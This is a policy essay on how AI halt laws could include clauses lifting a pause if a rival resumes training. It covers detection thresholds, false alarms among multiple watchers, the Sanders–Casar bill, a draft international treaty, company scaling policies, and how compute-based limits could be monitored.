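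*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) summarises Iklé's article. Iklé doubted that world opinion would punish a cheat for long, because "memory is so short". The injured country might not respond, in order to protect other policies that seemed more important. If it did respond militarily, it could take restorative measures, which restore the position it would have had without the agreement, or punitive measures, which go further and leave the cheat worse off. Iklé expected restorative measures to deter poorly, because a cheat gains if it isn't caught and roughly breaks even if it is.

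A suspension clause in an AI halt law is a restorative measure, so the objection that a cheat can break even applies to it. But a government that cheats breaks even only if it loses nothing when the agreement ends. A government that joined the halt because it feared a race would lose something it valued if its rival resumed development. The clause would be much less of a deterrent to a government that signed only to slow the others down.

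### Punishing when nobody has cheated

Firms in a cartel agree to produce less so that prices rise, and each could earn more by secretly breaking the agreement. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members cannot see each other's output. They see only the market price, which can fall because a member overproduced or because customers bought less.

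The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. When the market price drops below it, they all go back to competing for a fixed period and then restrict output again. If they choose the trigger and the length of the price war well, the extra profit from overproducing is no greater than the expected cost of making a price war more likely. So nobody cheats, and weak demand causes every price war.

The firms know this but fight the price war anyway, because if they ignored low prices, each of them could cheat without risk. In one example, the price falls below the trigger in 2.5 per cent of normal weeks and each price war lasts ten weeks, so the cartel spends about a fifth of its time punishing innocent members. Those figures are close to Porter's estimates for an American railway cartel of the 1880s.

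On this account, deterrence requires accepting an occasional false alarm. The comparison with AI is limited, however, because a cartel can restrict output again after ten weeks, whereas resumed AI development is hard to undo. Green and Porter also assume that the industry is stable and that every firm sees the same price, while governments under an AI halt would face growing computing power and hold different secret intelligence. It is also hard to imagine a legislature lifting a halt while believing that the rival had complied.

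Green and Porter mention another result that carries over better to an AI halt. The best cartel produces more than a monopolist would, giving up some profit in normal times to make price wars rarer and shorter. Similarly, a halt that permitted somewhat more development might leave less to gain from cheating, so its members could use a more forgiving trigger.

*Optimal Cartel Equilibria with Imperfect Monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1986) examines how forgiving a trigger should be in a cartel. Pearce later explained, in a passage reprinted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), that mild punishment over a wide range of outcomes is generally wasteful, because a wide range is worse at separating good behaviour from bad. It is better to wait for outcomes that point strongly to cheating and then punish hard.

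The advice to wait for strong evidence suits an AI halt, but punishing hard is more doubtful advice. A price war costs firms some profit, while an unrestricted AI race might kill the punishers. Raising a limit in steps, as the naval powers did in 1938, is safer after a false alarm but probably deters less.

### When suspending is worth the risk

Let p be the probability that the rival has defected, given everything the declarer knows. The decision then depends on two losses:

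- **F** is the loss from suspending wrongly. It measures how much worse off the country is if it resumes while the rival was keeping the halt than if it had stayed halted.
- **M** is the loss from staying halted while a rival proceeds. It measures how much worse off the country is than if it had resumed too.

Suspending has an expected loss of (1 − p) × F, and staying halted has an expected loss of p × M. The country should suspend when the second is larger, which works out as:

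p > F / (F + M)

If a false alarm and a missed defection would cause equal losses, the country should suspend once defection is more likely than not. If the loss from a false alarm would be four times as large, it should wait until it is 80 per cent sure.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a verified AI pause between two countries. Its payoffs, which are illustrative rather than estimated, can go into the formula. A country gets 2.5 if both stay halted, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it stays halted while the other develops. If a wrongful suspension leads to a race, F is 1.5 and M is 0.4, so the threshold is 1.5 / 1.9, or about 79 per cent.

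A shared risk of catastrophe raises this threshold. Gan's figures assume a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries halt, 20 per cent if one develops and 40 per cent if both do. If the last figure were 50 per cent, racing would be worth only 0.7, F would rise to 1.8, M would fall to 0.1, and the country would need to be about 95 per cent sure that its rival had defected. If the risk when both develop were above roughly 53 per cent, M would be negative, and the country should stay halted even if it were certain of the defection.

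M falls because it includes only the harm that resuming would avoid. A rival's reckless project endangers everyone, and starting a second one doesn't remove that danger.

This weakens deterrence, because a rival can make the same calculation and conclude that nobody would carry out the threat to resume. Gan finds this problem in a version of the model where a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research during the pause have made a race more survivable.

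Two officials with the same evidence can therefore disagree about suspending because they disagree about how dangerous AI is. An official who thinks the danger is small has a low F and will suspend on a weak report. A clause that lets the declarer choose the standard of proof also lets the declarer judge how dangerous AI is.

### One watcher or three

Suppose a rival has a 5 per cent chance of defecting in a given year. A watcher, such as an intelligence agency or an inspectorate, notices 60 per cent of defections and raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of the years without one. These numbers are made up. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such restrictions, but how detectable AI training would be is a separate question.

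In 1,000 such years the rival would defect 50 times, and the watcher would notice 30 of them. In the other 950 years it would raise 19 false alarms. So 30 of its 49 declarations, or about 61 per cent, would be right. That is much lower than one might expect from a 2 per cent false-alarm rate, because honest years far outnumber dishonest ones. If the rival defected in only 1 per cent of years, about 23 per cent of the same watcher's declarations would be right.

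With three such watchers, all working independently, the law could let any one of them declare a defection or require two to agree:

| | Sole watcher | Any one of three | Two of three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of detecting a defection | 60% | 94% | 65% |
| Chance of a false alarm in an honest year | 2% | 5.9% | 0.12% |
| Chance that a declaration is right | 61% | 46% | 97% |
| Chance of a wrongful suspension in ten honest years | 18% | 45% | 1% |

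If any one watcher can declare, the country misses very few defections, but more than half of its declarations are wrong. Requiring two watchers to agree nearly eliminates false alarms but misses about a third of defections, slightly fewer than a sole watcher misses.

With Gan's threshold of 79 per cent, only a declaration by two watchers would justify a suspension. It would still do so unless F were more than about 29 times M.

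### Watchers who share their sources

These figures hold only if the watchers make their mistakes independently, but allied governments often share intelligence. The E3's three separate declarations of 2025, for example, all relied on the same IAEA reports, so an error in those reports would have misled all three governments.

Suppose half of each watcher's false alarms come from a shared source that misleads all three at once. Even when two must agree, a declaration is right only about 77 per cent of the time, just below Gan's threshold, and the chance of a wrongful suspension in ten years of compliance rises from 1 per cent to about 10 per cent. If the watchers use all the same evidence and judge it the same way, they act as one watcher, and their declarations are right 61 per cent of the time however many must agree.

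Sharing evidence could also make each watcher more accurate, because an agency with a satellite image and an intercepted message can judge better than one with only the image. But once the watchers share evidence, their agreement adds little, and the combined evidence has to be good enough by itself.

### Reasons to accuse and reasons to keep quiet

In Green and Porter's cartel model, no firm has to accuse another of cheating, because every firm sees the price fall. An AI halt needs someone to declare a defection, and whoever does so will have their own interests.

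A government that wants its laboratories back at work has a reason to declare a defection too readily. In Gan's example, a country that develops AI while its rival stays halted gets a payoff of 3.2, compared with 2.5 from a mutual halt. If it expected the rival to stay halted, it would gain from declaring a defection even if it knew the rival was innocent. The rival's likely response discourages this. With these payoffs, a false declaration leaves the country better off unless there is at least a 32 per cent chance that the rival will resume in time. A public declaration warns the rival, which would probably respond, but a government confident of its head start might still take the risk.

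Other governments have reasons to stay silent. A country with no advanced laboratories gains little from a suspension and could lose trade with the country it accuses. Roberts observes that in a treaty with many members, cheating often threatens only some of them. Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members showed little in Iraq's. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that nobody had ever used the Chemical Weapons Convention's "challenge inspections", which one member can demand of another. The reason can't be a lack of suspicious cases, given what inspectors later found in Syria.

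An accuser that resumes development might lose trade, and its data centres could also become targets if *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is right. The paper predicts that states will disable a rival's threatening AI project instead of waiting for it to succeed.

Over-declaring can also lead to missed defections later. The Reagan administration alleged that the Soviet Union and its allies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but it failed to persuade many of its friends. Roberts writes that they concluded the United States could not be trusted to keep its evidence straight. He adds that other governments may find it more convenient to dispute American evidence than to act on it.

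The two-of-three rule works fairly well when one watcher is biased. Suppose one watcher raises a false alarm in 20 per cent of years without a defection. If it could declare a defection alone, it would be right only about 14 per cent of the time. If the other two watchers are careful and any two of the three must agree, declarations are right about 81 per cent of the time. A watcher that never declares makes defections harder to detect, because both of the others must then notice them. The chance of detection falls from 65 to 36 per cent.

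### How one false alarm can end every halt

Suppose five countries each have an AI halt law that lifts the halt if any of the other four resumes. One country's watcher mistakenly reports a defection, and that country's laboratories restart. The other four can then correctly declare a resumption, and their halts end too.

Stricter standards of proof in the other four countries would not stop this, because their declarations would be true. The group is therefore only as safe as its most easily triggered clause. If each country relies on a single watcher like the one above, and the five make mistakes independently, the chance that a false alarm ends every halt within ten years in which nobody defects is about 64 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for one country alone. If each country instead has three independent watchers and requires two to agree, the chance falls to about 6 per cent. Shared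 intelligence between countries would help in this case, because their mistakes would tend to coincide, leaving fewer occasions on which a false alarm could end the halts.

Some countries might still show restraint after a suspension clause takes effect, because the clause permits them to resume but doesn't require it. The United States didn't resume nuclear testing after its ban lapsed in 1998. But each government would have to hold back its own laboratories while another country's went ahead, even though its own law no longer required it to.

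Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found none with exit criteria that would void the whole treaty. Most deal with one state leaving while the others remain. Politicians have sometimes tried to link agreements without such a clause. Acton (2014), in *How to Respond to Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*, recounts that after Russia violated a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, some people urged the Obama administration to leave "this or other arms-control treaties". Acton thought there were better options, but officials would have less room to choose them if laws were linked automatically.

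### The case for a hair trigger

All of this favours a cautious trigger, but one that rarely goes off wrongly may be too slow or too forgiving to deter defection. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that if the other side can abandon an agreement as soon as it detects a defection, the defector has little time to build a lead and so less reason to defect.

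An automatic response may deter better still, because the rival cannot talk anyone out of it. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) argues that automated nuclear retaliation could strengthen deterrence by removing a government's option to hold back. It also warns that states may misjudge how much risk their adversaries will accept, which makes accidental escalation more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence could allow more time for safety work but considers the risk of escalation a serious drawback.

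Gan's example suggests how sensitive a trigger has to be. A country that secretly develops AI gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if the other side catches it in time, compared with 2.5 for complying. Complying becomes the better choice once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32 per cent. At the start of a pause, when a cheat needs about a year to catch up with the leader, a sole watcher, any one of three watchers, or two of three would reach that level. Requiring all three to agree would not, because they would detect only 22 per cent of defections. So at first, letting any one of three declare a defection adds false alarms and more deterrence than is needed.

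Secret projects become harder to detect in time as the pause goes on, because computing power keeps growing while development is halted. A project started after two years would need only 5.74 months to catch up. If each watcher's chance of noticing builds up evenly over time, the chance that at least two of the three would detect the project in time is about 29 per cent, slightly too low to deter it. The chance is about 35 per cent for a sole watcher and about 73 per cent for at least one of three. The case for a sensitive trigger therefore gets stronger the longer the halt lasts.

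Delay also shortens the time an agreement remains worth keeping. In Gan's main example, that period is 18.9 months if a country can respond at once, 14.8 months with a one-month delay, and 10.9 months with a two-month delay. A few weeks spent checking a report could therefore shorten it considerably.

But Gan assumes that every finding is true, and concedes that false findings could make an agreement harder to reach. A rival that expects a false alarm to end the halt anyway has less reason to comply until then. A government can respond faster by checking more often instead of accepting weaker evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that parties can typically detect violations several times sooner if they spend roughly that many times as much. Because countries will spend only so much, cheaper monitoring would help more than accepting weaker evidence. In Gan's example,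 halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement worthwhile until month 31.8.

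## Which AI halts depend on rivals, and what a resumption would look like

The best-known American proposal for an AI halt would pause development whatever other countries did. AI companies have been less willing to bind themselves unconditionally. OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted policies that let them relax their safety commitments if a competitor goes ahead, and each company judges for itself whether one has. Anyone who declares that a rival has resumed development also needs evidence, and a training run just over the proposed American limit would be fairly easy to hide.

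### An American pause with domestic conditions

In late September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538). The bill would permanently ban "artificial superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause work on "advanced" AI, and this pause is the part that most resembles an AI halt law.

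The House bill generally treats a system as advanced if its training took at least 10²⁵ operations (single calculations, such as multiplications), The Standard reports. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twice as many. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy any they had not yet released.

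The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written the required safety rules. Both conditions are domestic, so the American pause would stay in place even if China kept training larger models, or stopped and then resumed.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of their proposal, lists no suspension clause. A summary can leave things out, but this would be a strange omission. Critics kept asking the sponsors what would happen if China went ahead, and Casar gave other answers even though a suspension clause would have been the obvious one.

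Somebody would have to decide when the department was "fully staffed". The President would appoint its secretary, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* (2026), so a President who wanted development to resume could fill the posts quickly and accept undemanding rules. A President who disliked the department could prolong the pause by leaving posts vacant. The secretary would also adjust the 10²⁵ threshold every year. If the secretary could raise it, a large increase would work much like a suspension clause, and the secretary could justify it by pointing to China.

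The sponsors would pursue international agreements, coordinate with allies, and use measures such as export controls to stop others from building superintelligence. The new department would have to work with the State Department on the agreements, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). But the pause doesn't require an agreement to begin, and it continues even if the negotiations fail.

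An earlier Sanders bill, introduced in the Senate on 25 March (U.S. Senate, 2026), has the same structure. It would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. It would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without adequate AI laws. Other countries' laws would therefore affect their access to American chips, but not how long the American moratorium lasted.

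### The objection about China

MeriTalk reports that Representative Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, made the usual objection at a conference in September, calling it "extremely naive and extremely dangerous" to limit America and expect China to do the same. President Trump also argued that restrictions would help China. Casar acknowledged that even some supporters of limits, including some in the industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

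Casar replied that the pause should come with an "enforceable and verifiable treaty with China" and that stopping first would show China that the United States was serious. He added that Chinese developers train their models on American ones, so an American pause would slow China down too.

The last point is probably partly true. Developers can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, which costs less than starting from nothing. If the strongest American models stopped improving, Chinese companies would have less to copy. But they could go on copying what was already public and do their own research once they had caught up, so Casar's argument supports a short pause much better than a long one.

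Sanders compared the task to nuclear arms control, recalling that Ronald Reagan had worked out a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev (Associated Press, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, carried by the Los Angeles Times). That is a good precedent for negotiating with a rival but a poor one for stopping first, because Reagan kept deploying missiles in Europe while he negotiated the 1987 intermediate-range missile treaty, which bound both sides and let each inspect the other.

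Adding a suspension clause to this bill to answer Guthrie's objection would not be straightforward. The clause would have to refer to something China did after the American pause began. If China had never stopped, its next large training run would end the American pause, perhaps within weeks, and the pause would have inconvenienced American companies while achieving little else. A clause that refers to a rival's *resumption* only makes sense once the rival has stopped, so it needs an agreement first, or at least two pauses running at the same time.

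Neither bill had left committee by November 2026. Sanders and Casar had said their bill should be a top priority if Democrats won Congress, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, an original sponsor, called for the pause and the ban to top the party's agenda "on day 1".

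That day comes in January 2027, when the new Congress meets and all bills from the old one expire, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. Trump can veto it, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. Support is also uneven among people who worry about AI. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

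### A treaty that stops the defector

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has long warned that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American bill, and would track AI chips to verify compliance.

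Three articles deal with suspected cheating and departure:

- **Article XI, on disputes.** A party that suspects another raises the matter with it directly and expects an answer within days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the accuser can take the dispute to the agreement's governing bodies.
- **Article XII, on protective actions.** A party with credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence may act to prevent it. Sanctions and other mild measures normally come first, but the article allows for sabotage and, in the end, military force. The target need not be a member.
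- **Article XV, on withdrawal.** A party may leave if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, a formula borrowed from arms-control treaties. Before it goes, it must help to establish that it will be unable to build dangerous AI afterwards.

Each party can therefore decide for itself that another has defected, and in an emergency it can act without waiting for the governing bodies. "Credible evidence" is a higher standard than the belief needed to start the Iran snapback, but in either case nobody has to confirm the evidence beforehand. The governing bodies could examine a party's misuse of Article XII, but by then the party might already have bombed a data centre.

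If one party defects under this draft, the others must keep to the halt and may stop the defector. This works like the UN snapback, whereas a suspension clause would release the other parties from the halt. The draft rests on the view that superintelligence would be disastrous whoever built it. A government that thought the danger was small would find the arrangement very unattractive, because if a rival cheated, it would have to choose between using force and falling behind.

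The withdrawal article, Article XV, follows from the same reasoning. If a country could escape the halt by leaving, the article would amount to a suspension clause with a notice period. It also covers what a state that has left still owes the others, which the JCPOA left open. It is unclear whether a nuclear power would let inspectors dismantle its AI industry as it withdrew.

A country that joined such an agreement could not sensibly keep a suspension clause in its own halt law. If the clause took effect, laboratories that resumed work under national law would be breaking the treaty, and other members could treat them as targets.

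### What the companies promised

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quoted promises by three AI companies. Meta had said it would "stop development" and OpenAI that it would "halt further development" if their systems became too dangerous without safeguards. Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would pause the scaling of its models or delay their release if the models outpaced its safety measures. The senator's office presented the Act as a way to hold the companies to these promises, but did not mention what OpenAI and Anthropic had written about competitors.

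OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards the company's most capable models need. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capabilities, the framework's two danger levels, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the competitor, and share information to support its claim that it is more protective.

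OpenAI can make the declaration itself, without any outside body's agreement. The clause is otherwise quite careful. Much like the naval escalator clause of 1936, it requires the company to explain itself and limits how far it may depart from its rules. A competitor's release is public, so evidence of it is easier to get than evidence of secret training, but the competitor's safeguards are harder to find out about. A company could mistake unpublicized safeguards for missing ones, and it would have a commercial reason to do so.

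The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause. If another developer passed or was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its general promise to pause when its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

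The two policies depend on rivals in different ways:

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What matters about the rival | It has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | It is close behind, or ahead |
| What changes | OpenAI may lower its safeguards | Anthropic need not pause |
| Who decides | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Main evidence | The rival's release and what is known of its safeguards | An estimate of Anthropic's own lead |
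| Must the rival have done anything wrong? | Yes | No |

Under Anthropic's test, a competitor can release Anthropic from a pause by building models good enough that Anthropic no longer has a significant lead. This requires no defection, so nobody has to declare one. But the test is hard to apply, because companies keep their best models private for months before release and Anthropic can only guess how capable they are. Three companies of about equal strength could each correctly conclude that they lacked a significant lead, and none of them would pause.

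A company that stops alone loses customers and staff and may do little to slow its rivals, so it is understandable that a company would promise to pause only if it is comfortably ahead. But that promise covers the situation in which pausing hurts the company least, and it leaves out a close race, when the danger is probably greatest.

Executives have also said that they would slow down together. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Sen. Bernie Sanders' office in March 2026, cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as open to a pause or slowdown if others joined in. On the day the superintelligence bill appeared, the heads of two leading AI companies told the UN Security Council that they were willing to slow down and urged governments to agree on global rules, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.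 Such statements make a law with a suspension clause politically easier to pass, because the companies have more or less asked for one. They also mean that the companies would be the first to report that a rival had resumed once a halt was in force.

### How big is a forbidden training run?

The evidence that a resumption is likely to leave depends heavily on the size of the project. In December 2024, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, in about 2.8 million chip-hours. A common rule of thumb for estimating the computation used in training is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) used at each step by the number of word fragments in the training data, and then by six. For V3 that is 37 billion × 14.8 trillion × 6, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

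A model that alarmed American investors in January 2025 was trained with only about a third of the computing power that the Act would count as advanced. A Chinese company could train another like it without crossing the Act's threshold.

At the same rate, a run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 8.5 million chip-hours, and larger runs scale up in proportion. The table assumes that a run lasts three months and that each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts:

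| Operations | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | About 4,000 | 5 to 6 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ | About 40,000 | 50 to 60 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ | About 400,000 | 500 to 600 megawatts |

Newer chips would bring all these figures down. Even with the older chips, the smallest run uses about as much electricity as a few thousand American homes and would fit inside an ordinary commercial data centre. The largest would need as much as a medium-sized power station produces. An observer could reasonably hope to notice a secret project of the largest size, but would need luck or an informer to notice one of the smallest.

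### Chips, power and pictures from space

Chip purchases are the natural place to start, because a handful of companies make nearly all of the most advanced AI chips and most buyers are well known. But governments already struggle to track these purchases. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Less than 3 per cent of that number would be enough for a run of 10²⁵ operations.

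The width of that range matters as much as its middle. Outside experts could not estimate the number to within a factor of ten, even though these chips were already under export controls. China also makes its own AI chips, which never cross a border. And a country that stops training can keep the chips it has, so if it resumes with those, there are no purchases to find.

To close this gap, MIRI's draft would require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. At DeepSeek's rate, 16 chips would need about six years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so an unregistered cluster would be nearly useless on its own. But a cheater could link many small clusters together, and the rule works only if inspectors can find unregistered chips.

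Electricity use and satellite images work best for detecting large sites. Epoch AI estimates the power of big data centres partly from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, along with permits and company statements. A 500-megawatt site also needs a substation and heavy transmission lines, or its own generators. It takes many months to build, so observers would have several chances to spot it. A developer could try to hide the work by spreading it over several smaller sites, which would slow it somewhat, or by putting the chips underground or in an existing factory that already uses a lot of power.

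Even a perfect picture of a data centre doesn't show what its chips are doing. Companies use the same kinds of chips to train models and to run them for customers, so a halt that let people keep their existing chatbots would leave huge data centres lawfully in operation. A government could switch one of them from serving customers to training overnight without changing how the building looks. Construction is therefore decent evidence that somebody is preparing to exceed a limit, but weak evidence of a resumption, especially by a country that already has all the data centres it needs.

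### Inspectors, insiders and released models

Someone inside the building could tell whether the chips were training a model or serving customers, because training makes thousands of chips exchange data constantly in a regular pattern, while serving customers produces more scattered traffic. For projects that use thousands of advanced chips, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One relies on security features built into the chips, two rely on monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. But many of the technical tools do not exist yet, or nobody has tried hard to defeat them, so a law passed in 2027 could not count on them.

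The American bill would require companies building advanced AI to obtain a federal charter and open their systems, staff and facilities to regulators, Scripps News reports. No American statute can impose those requirements on a company in Shenzhen. Without a treaty, whoever could declare a defection under an American suspension clause would know a great deal about American compliance but would have to rely on spies, satellites and rumours to judge everyone else's.

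Informers have some of the best records in related fields, as the exposure of Iran's secret nuclear sites in 2002 showed. A secret AI project needs engineers who know what they are building, and some of them may have friends abroad or doubts about the work. They can also explain things that pictures can't show, such as what the model is for. But a project with a few thousand chips needs far fewer people than a uranium plant, and a state can vet and monitor them. A single informer may be lying or may have seen only part of the project, so the declarer would probably want physical evidence to support the story.

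A released model is the plainest evidence of a resumption. If a company publishes a model's parameters, outsiders can count them, make an informed guess about the amount of training data, and estimate the computing power used to within a factor of a few. If the company only sells access, they can compare the model's abilities and speed with those of known systems, which is less exact. But a release comes after the training is over, and the developer may have finished the model before the halt and held it back. A government that resumed training in secret for military purposes would have no reason to release anything.

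No single source is likely to catch a small project reliably. Without new monitoring technology or foreign inspections, the most useful sources today are satellites and power data, which should reveal the construction of very large sites, followed by chip records, which should expose careless buyers. An informer might expose any project, but governments can't count on having one. All of these sources are weakest against a country that already has plenty of chips installed and quietly starts training on a few thousand of them.

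### Operations are easier to count than intelligence

A number of operations is still a much better trigger than "superintelligence", because two governments that disagree about a training run can at least agree on what to measure. They can multiply the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run, and then argue over how much of the time the chips were busy. If the estimate is twenty times the limit, the run is over the limit even if the estimate is off by a factor of three.

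The Act's own publicity shows the alternative, because it defines superintelligence in two different ways. Sanders and Casar's summary covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range" of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Their press release, as reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only systems that exceed human performance across most domains. A model that equalled people at many tasks would meet only the first definition. A regulator with access to the model could choose one definition and test the model against it, but a foreign government that merely suspected the model existed could do neither.

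The Act's ban on "precursor characteristics" has a similar problem. Roll Call lists the ability to deceive people, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify the system's own functions. These are reasonable concerns, but each ability comes in degrees. If a suspension clause took effect when a rival's model could "deceive humans", a determined lawyer could probably invoke it against any good chatbot now on the market.

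A compute threshold also has an advantage in timing, because monitors can sometimes detect a large training run before it starts or while it is under way. Nobody can show that a system is superintelligent until it has been built, so a suspension clause that requires that proof would take effect too late to help.

### How better algorithms wear the threshold down

Counting operations is problematic because developers keep learning to get more performance from fewer operations. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months.

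If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take an eighth as many in two years. A hidden project would need 500 chips for three months instead of 4,000, and 500 chips draw less than a megawatt. Over the whole plausible range, the requirement would fall by a factor of 3 to 28. Compute would be as easy to measure as before, but the law's threshold would no longer identify the systems that worried the legislators.

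There is some evidence that small projects gain less from algorithmic progress than the averages suggest. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), tested important innovations separately in small experiments and could account for only a small part of the measured progress. They found much of the rest came from methods whose advantage grows with the scale of training. If they are right, efficiency has improved much more slowly for small models than for large ones, and a secret project with a few hundred chips would have more trouble catching up. A halt might also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers could no longer test ideas in the largest runs.

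The Act addresses this with an annual adjustment to the threshold. To keep pace with halving every eight months, the secretary would have to cut it to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ after one year and 1.25 × 10²⁴ after two. Each cut would legally cover more of the dangerous models, but it would also bring in smaller projects that are harder to detect, along with more ordinary businesses and university groups, which would complain to the secretary every year.

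MIRI's proposal would ban some of the research itself, so that the methods improve more slowly. This deals with the cause but makes inspectors' work even harder. A breakthrough in training methods may begin with a few people at a whiteboard, which satellites can't detect. Many useful experiments also need so little computing power that they look like ordinary software work.

A drafter therefore has to choose where to set the threshold. At 10²⁷ operations, foreign violations would be fairly visible, but rivals could do a great deal of dangerous work below it. A threshold of 10²⁴ would cover far more of that work, but whoever declares a defection would often have to guess whether one had occurred.

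## Writing a suspension clause for an AI halt law

Suppose Congress has settled on a training limit of 10²⁵ operations, the figure in the Sanders and Casar bill, and at least one rival country has also stopped training above it. The drafters still have to decide who can lift the American limit if the rival resumes, and on what terms. Nuclear, naval and UN practice offers precedents for some of these choices, but for the rest drafters can only draw lessons from failures elsewhere.

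### Who declares

A president can act quickly and sees the intelligence, but may want the halt to end. An agency of inspectors would understand training runs better and gain less from ending the halt, though the President would normally appoint its head. A legislature is slower but has to debate in public. An outside body would be more credible abroad, but it could take years to reach a finding if the accused country kept inspectors out, as Syria did.

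Requiring two declarers to agree prevents most false alarms, provided they don't rely on the same reports. The *No Nuclear Testing Without Approval Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, is a partial precedent. It would ban nuclear explosions unless a foreign state tests or every official on a list agrees that there is a "technical need" for a test. The officials' joint finding concerns American warheads, so a halt law would extend this requirement to findings about a rival's conduct.

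An AI law could name the President and the director of an AI inspectorate. The director would judge whether the run had happened, and the President would also judge whether resuming was wise. The law should give each a deadline to answer the other and treat silence as a refusal. Resolution 2231 had no such rule to settle what the Council presidents' inaction meant in 2020.

### What American law allows

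Under the Constitution, Congress can't give the House or the Senate alone the power to block the President from lifting the halt. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a law that let one chamber overturn the attorney general's decision to let an immigrant stay. Congress needed "passage by a majority of both Houses and presentment to the President", according to the ruling quoted in Ballotpedia's *Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) v. Chadha*.

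The Court also held that the veto was severable, so the rest of the statute survived without it. If the drafters of a halt law let the President suspend the halt subject to a Senate veto, a court could likewise strike down the veto and leave the President's power intact. They could write that the power to suspend ends if a court strikes down the veto, but it would be simpler not to rely on a one-chamber veto.

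Congress can use a joint resolution instead, which both chambers pass and the President signs or vetoes like any other bill. The drafters have to choose between two defaults:

- With a resolution of *disapproval*, the halt ends unless Congress acts. A President who had declared the defection would veto the resolution, so opponents would need two-thirds of both chambers. This works much like the reverse veto in the Iran snapback.
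- With a resolution of *approval*, the halt stays unless Congress acts. Congress could lift the halt by an ordinary law anyway, so the clause mainly helps by guaranteeing a quick vote.

The nuclear testing bill requires 180 days' notice and approval by two-thirds of senators. A President who claimed a technical need would get a fast track, with 60 days for committees to report and at most ten hours of Senate debate. A President responding to a foreign test would get no fast track, so the bill nearly reverses the 1992 clause, under which a foreign test was enough to lift the ban. The two-thirds rule is weaker than it looks, though, because a later Congress could repeal it by an ordinary majority.

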